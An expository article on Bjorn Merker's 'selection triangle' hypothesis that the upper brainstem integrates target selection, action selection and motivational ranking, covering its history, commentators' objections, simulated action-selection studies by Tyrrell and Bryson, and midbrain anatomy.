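# Merker's selection triangle and brainstem accounts of how competing needs are integrated

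## What the account claims and where it came from

The selection triangle is a hypothesis about what consciousness does for an animal and which part of the brain produces it. An animal must constantly decide which object or place to respond to (target selection), which of several incompatible movements to make (action selection), and how much weight to give each of its current needs (motivational ranking). In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued that these choices depend on one another, that the vertebrate brain combines them in the midbrain, and that the way it does so makes the animal conscious.

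Merker's account implies that consciousness is older than the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and can exist without it. Most neuroscientists look for consciousness in the cortex. Merker later wrote that the question behind his article was whether a lamprey (a jawless fish) might conceivably be conscious. The same reasoning would apply to children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of their cerebral hemispheres before birth.

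### What Merker means by consciousness

Merker uses "consciousness" to mean the state that any experience presupposes. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in the state, however simple. A vague feeling or a half-formed urge to move counts.

Merker illustrates the breadth of his definition with four sentences from Indian tradition, the "scale of sentience". The lowest, "This", stands for bare sensation. In the second, "This is so", the thing sensed has some definite character. The third, "I am affected by this which is so", adds the one who undergoes the experience. The last, "So this is I who am affected by this which is so", is self-consciousness. All four are conscious in Merker's sense, and even people reach the top of the scale only occasionally. Someone absorbed in watching a kettle boil is still conscious, even though they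 don't also note that they are seeing it. Merker uses the older term primary consciousness for experience of surroundings, body and feelings without such reflection.

Alain Morin, a commentator on the article, did not accept such a broad definition and preferred to concentrate on self-reflective consciousness. Merker replied that a focus on "full-blown" human consciousness would risk excluding patients with global aphasia, who have lost the use of language.

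Merker does not think the size or complexity of a nervous system determines whether an animal is conscious. A box jellyfish steers with a nerve net that has four pacemakers, and he sees no reason to think that it experiences anything. He thinks it lacks a particular arrangement of connections between particular functions, which a bigger net would not supply. His account therefore has to specify that arrangement.

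Consciousness also differs from wakefulness as neurologists use the word. They count a patient as awake if the eyes open as part of a cycle of sleeping and waking. In the vegetative state, which can follow severe brain damage, this cycle continues without awareness. So showing that the brainstem keeps an animal awake doesn't show that it makes the animal conscious. Responsiveness proves little by itself, since a thermostat responds to temperature. Neurologists do use it as a rough stand-in for consciousness in patients who cannot speak, because nobody doubts that human beings in general are conscious. Merker notes that when doctors get the diagnosis wrong, they more often miss consciousness than see it where it is absent. He holds that behaviour can never settle whether someone is conscious, and that this depends on whether a working neural mechanism of consciousness is present. His account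 therefore relies heavily on the argument for that mechanism, because without it the behaviour of an animal or a child that has no cortex is at most suggestive.

### The parts of the brain involved

The spinal cord widens into the brainstem, and the midbrain is the uppermost part of the brainstem proper. A narrow canal, the aqueduct, runs through the midbrain. The periaqueductal gray surrounds this canal and organises defence, reactions to pain and other emotional behaviour. Above it, the superior colliculus forms the midbrain's roof. Its stacked layers map the surrounding space and direct the turning of eyes, head and body. Anatomists call this structure the tectum in other vertebrates. The substantia nigra lies towards the midbrain's underside and carries part of the output of the basal ganglia, a group of linked nuclei that help select actions and lie mostly deep in the hemispheres. A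 loose network of cells, the reticular formation, fills much of the midbrain's core.

The diencephalon lies in front of the midbrain. Its floor is the hypothalamus, which regulates feeding, mating, aggression and other motivated behaviour. The thalamus, higher up, relays most sensory signals to the cortex. Just below it is the zona incerta, an inhibitory region that Merker proposes as an arbiter among competing signals. In humans, the cerebral hemispheres, with the cortex on their surface, cover all of these structures. "Upper brainstem" here means the midbrain together with the base of the diencephalon. Merker calls this region the "mesodiencephalon".

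Merker uses "cortex" to include the dorsal thalamus, the large part of the thalamus that works with the cortex, and "brainstem" to include the rest of the diencephalon. These definitions matter whenever the evidence comes from a brain that has lost its hemispheres but kept some thalamus.

The argument relies heavily on the location of the motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive the muscles. They all lie in or below the midbrain, so whatever the hemispheres contribute to behaviour has to pass through the narrow junction between the diencephalon and the midbrain.

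### From arousal to a central system

Until the late 1940s researchers widely assumed that the cortex governed its own sleeping and waking. Then Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun (1949) electrically stimulated the brainstems of anaesthetised cats while recording the cortex's electrical activity, as the textbook chapter Macmillan's *Neural Bases of Sleep* explains. To their surprise, the large, slow waves in the recording gave way to the fast, shallow ones of an alert animal. Damage to the same brainstem sites could leave animals drowsy or even comatose.

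Hardly anyone now disputes that the brainstem controls arousal, and it is commonly pictured as a light switch. Scientific American's *The Footprints of Consciousness* uses that image in a heading to make the point that even a small injury to parts of the brainstem can cause a profound and lasting loss of consciousness. In this picture, the brainstem only enables consciousness. Douglas Watt, another of Merker's commentators, thought this "dumb arousal" idea had held the field back. He pointed out that patients in a vegetative state are awake but not conscious, often despite extensive damage to the upper brainstem. On his argument, the damaged tissue must have done something besides keep them awake. A defender of the switch view could answer that many such patients have also lost the use of much of their cortex, so Watt's observation leaves the matter open.

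The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurophysiologist Herbert Jasper, working in Montreal, had already gone well beyond the idea of a switch. Their 1954 book on epilepsy drew on 750 patients whom Penfield treated between 1928 and 1953, according to the encyclopedia entry *Penfield, Wilder Graves*. The brain has no pain sensors, so he could operate under local anaesthetic while the patient stayed awake and talked. He first stimulated the exposed cortex with an electrode to find the areas he had to spare, then cut out the tissue responsible for the seizures while the patient kept talking.

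Merker redraws three of the large removals, two from the back of the right hemisphere and one from the front of the left, all reaching the midline. None of these patients lost consciousness, even during the cutting. Penfield and Jasper added that removing an entire hemisphere deprives a patient of certain kinds of information and certain abilities, but not of consciousness.

Every patient in these operations kept a good deal of cortex. The operations therefore show that no single removed region was indispensable, but the cortex as a whole still might be. Merker grants that massive damage to both hemispheres in an adult typically leads to a vegetative state. But he argues that such damage also disrupts the many brainstem mechanisms that normally receive signals from the cortex, so we can't infer what the cortex was doing just from what the patient has lost. This argument weakens the vegetative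 cases as evidence against his account, without making them evidence for it.

Penfield and Jasper proposed a "centrencephalic system", a central region that receives signals from both hemispheres and coordinates them in conscious and voluntary action. They based this partly on the operations and partly on absence seizures, brief lapses of consciousness that begin in both hemispheres at once. They placed the system, rather vaguely, in the midbrain reticular formation and the parts of the thalamus that continue it. They thought it could not work independently of the cortex and normally operated only by employing various cortical areas.

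Neurologists no longer accept the proposal as an explanation of generalised seizures, and Jasper, in his autobiography, called the brain mechanisms behind the term hypothetical. Penfield kept the central idea. In a 1970 lecture, *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972), he described a special mechanism for the mind. He thought an epileptic discharge in centrally placed gray matter could arrest this mechanism, after which the patient carries on as an automaton. He regarded the interaction of mind and brain as an unsolved riddle. Merker adopts the central mechanism and proposes that it helps determine what the animal does next.

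### Two senses of "higher"

Penfield and Jasper held that their system was anatomically below the cortex but functionally above it. Merker reconciles these claims by distinguishing two meanings of "higher". A structure is higher in cognitive terms if it handles information in more sophisticated ways, as the cortex does in recognising a face or following an argument. It is higher in control terms if its output prevails when different parts of the nervous system push behaviour in different directions. The cortex easily ranks highest in cognitive terms, but not necessarily in control terms, because the motor cortex is only one of many sources of input to the motor neurons. Others include the reticular formation and the circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord that generate rhythmic movement.

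When a fasting person passes a bakery, the frontal cortex has prevailed if an effort of will keeps them walking. If they are hungry enough to go in, a more primitive mechanism has overridden the frontal cortex. Merker makes the same point about fear and pain.

The commentators Francisco Barceló and Robert Knight put the prefrontal cortex at the top of the hierarchy for cognitive control. Merker agreed that it exerts a strong influence from above, but replied with the example of a macaque stung by an insect while reaching out to respond in a visual test. The monkey pulls back its hand and starts to defend itself, and some of this may begin before signals have passed through the prefrontal cortex. Cortical mechanisms then assess what has happened.

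Few people would dispute the example, but it shows only that brainstem mechanisms sometimes prevail, not that one brainstem system regularly occupies the top position. Merker also needs a further argument to get from control to experience, since a reflex can interrupt a plan without anyone supposing that the reflex is conscious.

### What the brainstem could do alone

Merker sets out four ways the cortex and brainstem might be related, adapting a diagram that the physiologist Alfred Fessard published in 1954. In all four, the brainstem has to activate the cortex for normal waking function. They differ in where the integration that makes a state conscious takes place. The last column of the table shows what each would imply for a brain without a cortex.

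| View | Where the integration takes place | Without a cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex alone | In connections between cortical areas | No consciousness |
| Cortex with a relay | In the cortex, by way of a lower station such as the thalamus | No consciousness |
| Centrencephalic | In a brainstem system and the cortex working together | No consciousness, if the system cannot work alone |
| Brainstem alone | In the upper brainstem | A simple, primary consciousness |

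Merker defends the last two views, each for a different kind of brain. In a brain with a working cortex, he thinks the upper brainstem works with the cortex and is essential to consciousness. When the cortex is missing, especially if it was lost before birth, he thinks the upper brainstem may support a simple consciousness by itself, a claim Penfield and Jasper never made.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Merker's article with 27 commentaries. According to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*, nearly half of them agreed that the inner workings of consciousness lie in the brainstem. The supporters included Jaak Panksepp, who, like Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms, has a brainstem theory of his own. Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees, however, doubted that activity in any single area of the human brain would be enough for consciousness. The most common complaint was that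 Merker had neglected the forebrain.

In his reply, Merker said he took for granted that the contents of adult human consciousness come largely from the cortex and thalamus. These structures produce the solid, three-dimensional world that people see. A midbrain by itself might produce only a flat map of directions on which moving spots show up against noise. He suggested that if one could project this map over the ordinary visual scene, it would add nothing of substance and might go unnoticed. The midbrain's relative contribution would be larger in vertebrates with smaller forebrains.

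Merker calls the upper brainstem essential in an intact human being because it affects which contents become conscious. The colliculus excites the thalamic nuclei most closely tied to attention, and the zona incerta inhibits them. Together, the two structures help select among competing contents.

Merker's confidence varies. In the article's abstract he refers to evidence that children born without a cortex are conscious, but in his reply to the commentators he says only that the brainstem "might be capable" of supporting some form of experience in such a case. The claim that the brainstem helps determine what people are conscious of also needs separate evidence from the claim that it can support experience without a cortex. The brainstem might help choose among cortical contents but produce no experience without a cortex, which is close to what Penfield and Jasper believed. Conversely, the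 midbrain might give a lamprey some dim awareness of its surroundings but have little to do with what a human adult is conscious of.

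## Why needs, targets and actions are better chosen together

Merker's argument for the selection triangle starts from the fact that an animal has several needs at any moment but can usually act on only one. It seldom finds food, shelter and mates in the same place, and each requires behaviour that rules out the others, so it can't graze and court at the same time. The time and effort it spends on one need are lost to the rest.

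An animal can meet a need only where its surroundings offer the means, so scheduling its needs well would not be enough. Opportunities are scattered, many of them move, and some nearby things are dangerous. The animal has to detect, locate and identify opportunities and dangers in real time, often with several in view at once.

How easily an animal can use an opportunity to meet a need depends on the state of its body. Merker describes an action as a series of positions and postures that the body goes through, so the effort an opportunity requires depends partly on where that series starts. A rabbit running flat out towards a hedge can slip through a gap in front of it with almost no extra effort. To use an equally close gap behind it, the rabbit would have to brake, turn and speed up again. Energy reserves matter too, since a distant meal may be out of reach for an exhausted animal.

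An animal could still make each choice separately, ranking its needs by size, picking the nearest object as its target and carrying on with whatever movement is easiest. Merker accepts that the three processes can contribute to behaviour independently, and simple arrangements of this kind can work well. The philosopher David Spurrett gives an example in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (2014). Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they run into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. A hormone released during laying overrides feeding by stopping the mouth from moving, so the slugs spare their eggs without weighing hunger against offspring.

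An override like this suits a conflict that always has the same right answer, but it is less useful when the answer depends on what the animal needs, what is nearby and which way the animal is facing.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an animal can walk to one of three places. Food is 9 metres behind the animal and would relieve 10 units of need. Water is 2 metres ahead and would relieve 8 units. Shelter is 1 metre ahead and would relieve 1 unit. Each metre walked subtracts 0.5 units from the benefit, and turning round subtracts 1 unit.

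If the animal chooses by its greatest need, it goes to the food. It gains 10 units but loses 4.5 on the walk and 1 on the turn, for a net gain of 4.5. If it chooses the nearest target, it goes to the shelter and gains only 0.5. If it works out the net benefit of each option before choosing, it goes to the water, which gives 8 units minus 1 for the walk, a net gain of 7.

The best choice changes when the needs or the body's position change:

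| Situation | Food | Water | Shelter | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described, facing the water | 4.5 | 7 | 0.5 | Water |
| Hungrier (food relieves 14), facing the water | 8.5 | 7 | 0.5 | Food |
| Less thirsty (water relieves 7), facing the water | 4.5 | 6 | 0.5 | Water |
| Less thirsty (water relieves 7), facing the food | 5.5 | 5 | −0.5 | Food |

The last two rows differ only in the animal's heading, which is enough to change the choice. But with the original thirst of 8, the animal should go to the water even when it is facing the food, because the water scores 6 units and the food 5.5. If it were running, so that turning took 3 units off the water's score instead of 1, it should keep going towards the food.

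In this example, the order in which the animal eats and drinks matters, even though it will eventually need both food and water. If it drinks first, it walks 13 metres and turns once, which takes 7.5 units of effort. If it eats first, it walks 20 metres and turns twice, which takes 12. Both orders relieve the same 18 units of need, but drinking first saves 4.5 units of effort. Merker has this kind of saving in mind.

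### A common scale for needs

The arithmetic works because hunger, thirst, walking and turning are all measured in the same units. An animal's body has no such common unit. Shortages of water and food are different physical conditions, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for one to be larger than the other.

The ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly took up this problem in 1975. They started from the observation that one can always sort a species' behaviour into classes that exclude one another. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* says more simply that animals cannot do "more than one thing at a time". Time therefore has an opportunity cost. An animal that spends an hour feeding gives up whatever it could have gained by doing something else in that hour.

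If only one class of behaviour can occur at a time, the tendencies towards different behaviours must converge somewhere before they reach the muscles, and one must prevail there. The comparison would be straightforward if the animal could convert them all into a common currency, a single scale for comparing different needs and trading them off. Spurrett calls this the "final common path" argument and traces it back at least to the physiologist Charles Sherrington. As he presents it, a bottleneck in the control of behaviour makes a shared measure of value more likely. *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?* (Spurrett, 2009) attributes to various economists and students of behaviour the stronger claim that options must share a scale even to count as competing.

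The sea slug is a problem for the stronger version because its hormone settles a conflict without any scale. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends the common currency but lists several other ways to select an action. An animal might follow fixed rules that link situations to actions, or repeat whatever it has done most often. It might also rank its options without registering how much better one is than another, whereas a currency has to include those amounts.

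The worked example shows why the amounts matter. Ranking food above water by need, and water above food by closeness, doesn't let the animal work out whether 2 extra units of relief are worth 7 extra metres and a turn. An animal that faces many such trade-offs, in varying amounts, would do much better with something like a common scale for comparing relief with travel.

A currency can also exist only in the observer's description. A biologist might find that a bird forages as if to maximise its energy intake per hour, although nothing in the bird's brain represents that rate. Spurrett contrasts this with a chess program that attaches a value to each possible position and uses the values to choose a move. Merker's proposal needs a currency that the brain actually uses, as the chess program uses its values.

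Some of the evidence for an internal scale comes from experiments, described by Spurrett, in which Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between rewards they could taste and electrical stimulation of the brain. When a reward combined the two, the rats valued it at roughly the sum of its parts. A ranking alone would not produce sums, so Shizgal and Conover inferred that the brain represents both rewards on one dimension. The inference is reasonable, but it concerns how rats compare rewards and doesn't show that the same scale covers the time and effort of turning round.

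In *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that the currency is pleasure, and that an animal resolves the trade-offs between its motivations by maximising it. A person who is both cold and hungry would stay by the fire until the prospect of eating became more pleasant than the warmth. Cabanac measured pleasure in humans by asking them to rate it, and in animals by observing what they chose. The animal measure risks being circular, because if an animal's choices define its pleasure, it can hardly fail to choose what pleases it most. The human ratings are more informative, because a person could rate one option as more pleasant and choose the other.

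Cabanac's version adds a claim about experience that McFarland and Sibly's argument does not depend on. A chess program compares positions on a single scale, but nobody thinks it feels pleasure. Mark Solms, who also locates the source of feeling in the brainstem, objects to the idea that an animal can add up its needs.

### From needs to all three choices

A common currency, in its basic form, lets the brain weigh one need against another. Merker extends the principle to targets and actions. An animal's needs, the objects around it and the movements it can make each vary in many ways. He argues that the brain can achieve the available gains in efficiency only by bringing all three into a common framework where they can constrain one another.

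Merker describes this framework as a "coordinate space". A scale could represent thirst as 8 and hunger as 10, but to work out how hard the water is to reach, the brain also has to relate the water's position to the body's position and heading. That requires something like a map that includes the body.

Building such a framework is hard because the brain has no direct access to the things it must compare. It receives patterns of light on the retina, signals from muscles and joints, and chemical signs of the body's condition. From these it must work out where things are and what the body could do about them, which engineers call an inverse problem. The signals also differ in form. Vision and hearing are more like each other than either is like the arrangement of joints and muscles it helps to guide. And the animal's own movements change what it senses. The efficiency of choosing needs, targets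 and actions together doesn't by itself establish that vertebrates solved these problems in the midbrain, or that the solution makes them conscious. Merker himself says the efficiency gains support some sort of central system but don't settle how it joins the three choices.

Merker has not given a formula for the triangle's output either. In his reply to the commentators, he suggests that it might be a vector, a quantity with several components, that marks the animal's prevailing concern at each moment. He comes closest to naming this quantity with the word "consequentiality", meaning whatever matters to the animal, for innate or learned reasons. He writes that a more exact account must wait for a formal model.

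### Tests with a simulated animal

Researchers in artificial intelligence and animal behaviour had been studying similar problems before Merker wrote. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, Tyrrell (1993) built a simulated world to compare ways of choosing what to do. A small male animal had to find food and water, avoid predators and other hazards, keep clean, return to its den at night and mate. It often misperceived anything that was not right next to it. Its score was the number of times it mated before it died.

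Tyrrell first tried a mechanism in which each need produced a drive and the strongest drive won. The drive to drink depended only on the animal's shortage of water:

drive to drink = 0.95 × water deficit

The animal walked straight past good food and water unless it happened to be pursuing them already. Tyrrell then changed the formula to include a water stimulus, a measure of the water that the animal could perceive or remember:

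drive to drink = 0.95 × (water deficit + water deficit × water stimulus)

With a deficit of 0.4, the drive is 0.38 when no water is present and 0.76 when the water stimulus is at its maximum of 1. A moderately thirsty animal will therefore stop at a pool even if another drive is at 0.6. Because the formula multiplies the stimulus by the deficit, an animal that isn't thirsty ignores the pool, and a very thirsty animal still searches for water when none is in sight.

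This second version averaged 6.23 matings across four variants of the simulated world. Tyrrell reports that the first version behaved badly but gives no score for it, so we can't tell how much the change improved the score. A mechanism based on the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's model averaged only 2.71, but that comparison is weak evidence about joint selection, because Lorenz's model also combines needs with what the animal perceives. It differs in treating a need as water collecting in a tank, so the pressure to act depends on how long the need has lasted. In the simulation, the water level drifted away from the animal's actual condition.

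Tyrrell later developed a mechanism that comes closer to Merker's idea, the Extended Rosenblatt and Payton architecture (ERP). The drive mechanism picks a winning need and then the best action for that need alone. In ERP, all the needs influence the possible actions at once, and the animal chooses only at the level of particular movements. It can therefore choose a compromise, such as a direction that leads towards water and away from a predator. ERP also gives less weight to options that are distant or uncertain, so the animal may choose a small meal nearby over a large one that it remembers only vaguely.

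In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson later challenged the idea that an animal should take all its needs and perceptions into account at once. The paper compares ERP with Bryson's own system, Edmund, which has a list of priorities, with fleeing from predators and then mating near the top. At each step, Edmund attends to the highest priority that the situation calls for and ignores information relevant only to the others. Bryson ran Tyrrell's original program for the comparison and confirmed his results.

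| World | Drives with stimuli (Tyrrell) | ERP (Bryson) | Edmund (Bryson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.44 | 8.09 | 9.12 |
| Variant 1: poorer perception | 3.29 | 3.61 | 4.02 |
| Variant 2: poorer navigation | 6.41 | 8.16 | 9.67 |
| Variant 3: altered movement and energy costs | 8.78 | 13.38 | 11.23 |

ERP averages about 8.3 matings, a third more than the drive mechanism. This is the best support in these simulations for choosing needs, targets and actions together. But ERP differs from the drive mechanism in several ways, and it isn't clear from the scores which difference produced the gain.

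Edmund beat ERP in three of the four worlds and lost clearly in the third variant, where running and mating used much less energy. Across all four worlds, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Bryson then made food much scarcer. ERP's average fell to about 6.1, while Edmund's hardly changed, at 8.3. ERP again won only in the third variant. Edmund was also far simpler, with 26 numerical thresholds compared with ERP's 264 weights. Bryson argues that this simplicity is Edmund's main advantage, because a designer, or evolution, has to find settings that work, which is easier when there are fewer of them.

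The paper acknowledges that Bryson had some advantages as the later designer. Bryson had a score to beat, adjusted Edmund after watching how it died, and then tried random values for six of its thresholds in 4,400 trial runs. Still, the result counts against the assumption that more integration is always better.

Edmund counts less heavily against Merker because it also combined needs, targets and actions where this mattered most. In an early version of its plan, the animal would stop to feed or drink only if it needed something and that thing was available. At first it kept running into cliffs and harmless animals when it chased a mate, and Bryson fixed this by making the choice of direction take them into account. Edmund only gave up trying to weigh everything all the time. Neither Tyrrell nor Bryson tested the selection triangle directly, which would mean cutting a single link in one animal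 and leaving the rest alone, for instance by hiding the body's heading from the process that chooses targets.

### The dispute over "optimize"

In the abstract of his article, Merker presents the selection triangle as a way to "optimize" integration for action. The psychologist R. Allen Gardner, in an otherwise enthusiastic commentary, doubted that animals can do this. Drawing on work by Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, Gardner pointed out that an animal almost never has enough information to find the best course of action and must act promptly to succeed. Animals and people therefore do better with "fast and frugal" rules of thumb, which give useful but not optimal answers.

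Merker replied that he meant "optimize" in the sense of "achieve savings", not in any mathematical sense. An animal with the selection triangle would direct its eyes, head and body more efficiently than it could without one. The triangle would also leave simpler mechanisms in place, since he thinks of its output more as a bias on behaviour than as a command. Replying to another commentary, by Tony Prescott and Mark Humphries, he even allowed that an animal could perhaps control its behaviour, including selecting actions, without the triangle. It would lose some efficiency, but he did not know how much.

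This reply answers Gardner, since a rule of thumb can save effort without being optimal, but it leaves Merker with a claim that is harder to test. Brain tissue uses energy and comparisons take time, so natural selection would favour the triangle only if its benefit outweighed the energy and time it used. Merker estimates neither side of that balance. He expects the benefit to be greatest when a moment's hesitation could be disastrous, as in a fight. An animal also has the least time to compare its options then, so the triangle would have to work very fast to be useful.

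## The midbrain structures that are said to join the three choices

Merker places the selection triangle in the upper part of the midbrain, in the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal gray beneath it. In his account, signals about targets, needs and actions meet in the intermediate and deep layers of the colliculus, which then direct movements of the eyes, head and body.

### How the three signals arrive

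The colliculus deals with targets. Benavidez, Bienkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Organization of the inputs and outputs of the mouse superior colliculus*, list seven layers (three superficial, two intermediate and two deep). The superficial layers are exclusively visual, according to *Pathways from the Superior Colliculus to the Basal Ganglia*. The layers below them also receive signals about sound, touch and pain and, in some species, infrared radiation, electric fields or echoes.

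Each of these senses has its own map of the space around the animal, and the maps lie one above another. A sound from the left therefore excites cells close to those that respond to a light on the left. The colliculus also has a map of movements, which lines up with the sensory maps, as Farrow, Isa and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Superior Colliculus/Tectum*. Activity at one point can therefore easily trigger a turn towards the matching place.

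Merker thinks vertebrates needed this arrangement because their eyes move. Once an eye can turn in its socket, a spot on the retina no longer corresponds to a fixed direction from the head, whereas the ears stay where they are. To match a sight with a sound, the brain has to correct for where the eyes are pointing. A brain that does this can sample its surroundings efficiently, as long as the animal's needs help to steer its gaze.

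Signals about needs come from the hypothalamus. Some of its fibres run directly to the intermediate and deep layers of the colliculus, but many more go to the periaqueductal gray, which has two-way connections with the deep layers just above it. The periaqueductal gray consists of long columns that correspond to broad kinds of situation, such as escapable and inescapable pain.

The basal ganglia supply the signal about actions. Their output reaches the colliculus through inhibitory fibres from the substantia nigra, which end in a patchwork of small compartments in the colliculus's intermediate layers. The basal ganglia therefore act on the colliculus by varying how strongly they inhibit its cells.

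| Choice | Where the signal comes from | Where it enters the colliculus |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The colliculus's own maps of space | Throughout the layers |
| Motivational ranking | Hypothalamus, directly and through the periaqueductal gray | Intermediate and deep layers |
| Action selection | Basal ganglia, through the substantia nigra | Intermediate layers |

The thirsty animal in the earlier example had water and shelter in front of it and food behind. In Merker's scheme, its collicular maps would mark the places it could sense, the hypothalamus would bias the choice toward the water, and the substantia nigra would inhibit some movements more than others. The colliculus would then send the winning combination to the reticular formation, which helps coordinate the turn. The same midbrain tissue also produces escape movements and some inborn postures. Merker emphasises gaze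 because it leads many other actions, just as people usually look at an object before their hand reaches it.

### Do the signals really meet?

Merker bases his case for this meeting point on anatomy, as fibres from all three sources end in the same layers. Later work in mice broadly supports this, but the fibres mix less evenly than his diagram suggests.

Benavidez and colleagues injected tracers at 86 sites across the cortex of 44 mice and followed the labelled fibres into the colliculus. The fibres fell into four zones, arranged from the midline to the outer edge. The outermost zone received no visual input and was connected mainly with the parts of the cortex that deal with touch and movement. The zone beside it received signals about sight, sound, touch and movement. The amount of mixing therefore varies across the colliculus, at least for signals from the cortex.

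The separation extends to single cells. *Transcriptomic encoding of sensorimotor transformation in the midbrain* compares two types of collicular cell, which differ in the genes they express. One type, marked by the gene *Cbln2*, receives direct input from the retina and the primary visual cortex. The other, marked by *Pitx2*, receives input from the substantia nigra, the motor cortex, the zona incerta and several areas that deal with touch, but no direct input from the retina or the primary visual cortex. The two types seem to share no inputs.

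The *Pitx2* cells drive turns of the head, and vision can influence them only through other cells. *Kinetic features dictate sensorimotor alignment in the superior colliculus* traces the collicular cells that connect to the *Pitx2* cells and finds about 12% in the superficial visual layers. Most of the others lie close to the *Pitx2* cells, in the intermediate layers.

If the colliculus does join the three choices, it probably does so through connections between different types of cell, and no single type has to receive all the inputs directly. That is compatible with Merker's proposal, which concerns the structure as a whole. But anatomy can't show what a fibre from the hypothalamus signals, or how much it changes which target is selected.

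### The bottleneck argument

Merker has a more general reason for looking in this part of the brain. No motor neurons lie above the midbrain, so everything the forebrain contributes to behaviour must pass through the narrow junction between the diencephalon and the midbrain. The cortex does a great many things at once, but an animal has one body and must do one thing after another. Merker concludes that information must be massively reduced between the forebrain and the muscles, and he regards a bottleneck as "exactly what is needed" to turn parallel activity into a coherent sequence.

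The reduction is real, but it would be necessary even if the junction were wide, because a body can't carry out two incompatible movements at once. An animal can walk, chew and look to one side at the same time, so several commands must be able to pass through the junction together, and the brain doesn't have to settle on a single action there.

The argument also leaves open where the decision is made. Richard Krauzlis, a commentator whose own research supported a role for the colliculus in choosing targets, noted that many researchers see it as a conduit for choices that the cortex and other areas have already made. Merker answered that so many inputs converge on the colliculus, and interact so richly inside it, that the cortex and the substantia nigra might not always be able to determine the result. He agreed that the question needed evidence. Krauzlis had suggested that a crucial test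 would be to inactivate the cortical areas involved in choosing targets and see how this changes cell activity elsewhere, including in the colliculus.

The selection could also happen in front of the junction, behind it or on both sides. The basal ganglia, for instance, have parts on both sides, with their main input structure, the striatum, in front of the junction and the substantia nigra behind it.

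Merker adds an evolutionary argument. The remote ancestors of vertebrates probably resembled the lancelet, a small filter feeder that has no cerebral hemispheres. The forerunners of the midbrain and diencephalon were then the highest part of the nervous system. When the hemispheres appeared, they dealt mostly with smell, and they could influence behaviour by sending fibres back to the existing control system. Merker argues that this arrangement still worked when the hemispheres became much larger, so it never needed replacing.

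This makes it plausible that the midbrain kept its old role, but evolution could also have moved some of that role to the cortex. Merker rejects this second view, which neuroscientists call the corticalization of function. He holds that old mechanisms keep working where they evolved while newer ones add to them. The bottleneck isn't evidence for either view, because the fibres would have to pass through it in both cases.

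### The zona incerta as an arbiter

Merker suggests that the zona incerta settles the competition among all these signals. By his count of the published work, this small region has direct connections with about 50 separate structures, from the spinal cord to the olfactory bulb. Many of these connections run in both directions. He considers the figure conservative because he didn't count areas of the cortex individually.

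A central arbiter would reduce the wiring needed for many structures to compete with one another. If each of *n* structures sends a fibre to every other, the brain needs *n*(*n* − 1) connections, or 2,450 for 50 structures, and many of these would have to run the length of the brain. If each structure instead has one connection to a central hub and one back, the brain needs only 2*n*, or 100. Adding a fifty-first structure would require 100 more connections in the direct scheme but only 2 more with a hub.

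Every signal must still compete with every other inside the hub, so the *n*(*n* − 1) pattern of connections returns, but over very short distances. Merker's diagram shows four subdivisions of the zona incerta on each side of the brain. If each of these eight subdivisions connects to the other seven, the hub has 56 internal connections. Many cells in the zona incerta are inhibitory, so he proposes that the signals suppress one another until one prevails.

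The zona incerta passes the result to the intermediate and deep layers of the colliculus through inhibitory fibres that preserve the layout of the map, so it could suppress a response to one direction. The fibres coming back from the colliculus don't preserve the map, so Merker infers that the zona incerta influences the colliculus more precisely than the colliculus influences it.

There is much less evidence about what the region does than about its connections. Merker describes the wiring scheme as an idealisation that needs refinement. He also cites a 1979 experiment in which damage to the zona incerta produced no conspicuous deficit in rats. He expected this, because on his account an animal without a zona incerta could still eat, drink and flee, but would match its needs to its opportunities less well. The explanation is consistent, but it means that the lack of an obvious deficit can't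 count against his account. To test the idea, an experimenter would have to give rats with this damage a task in which needs and opportunities keep changing, and measure how much efficiency they lose.

### How a circuit picks a winner

Mutual inhibition can produce a clear choice, but only if the circuit has the right strength and layout. The next table shows this with invented numbers. Signal A has an input strength of 10 and signal B has 8. Each signal's output is its input minus the inhibition it receives, with a minimum of zero.

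| Inhibition acting on each signal | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| Half of the other's output | 8 | 4 |
| 90% of the other's output | 10 | 0 |
| 90% of both outputs, including its own | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Weak inhibition widens the gap between A and B but leaves both active, while strong inhibition silences B. When the signals also inhibit themselves, the gap shrinks back to 2 and neither silences the other, even though the inhibition between them is as strong as before.

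Mysore and Kothari (2020), in *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, work out what a circuit needs in order to choose reliably. They start from a measure of how much each option is worth to the animal, which they call its norm and which must allow comparison on a common scale. From there they identify six tasks:

- compare the options
- pick the best one even when the others are nearly as good
- keep doing so when the values change
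- handle any pair of options
- handle more than two options at once
- produce exactly one winner

They match each task to a feature of the wiring. To separate options of similar worth, for example, they propose a "donut-like" pattern, in which each option inhibits its competitors but not its own position, which is the hole in the donut. The last two rows of the table show the effect of this hole. To keep up with changing values, the competitors have to inhibit one another in a loop, so that a weakening signal also suppresses the others less.

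Barn owls have a midbrain circuit of this kind. *Donut-like organization of inhibition underlies categorical neural responses in the midbrain* describes cells in the intermediate and deep layers of the owl's tectum that behave like switches. They fire rapidly while the stimulus in their part of space has the highest priority and drop abruptly to a lower rate when a distant stimulus gains a higher priority. Priority here combines how physically striking a stimulus is with how much it matters to the animal's behaviour.

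The inhibition behind this competition comes from a neighbouring midbrain nucleus called the Imc. *Distinct neural mechanisms construct classical versus extraclassical inhibitory surrounds* reports that the Imc has its own map of relative priority. The Imc does some of the computing itself, since its output is more than an inverted copy of its input.

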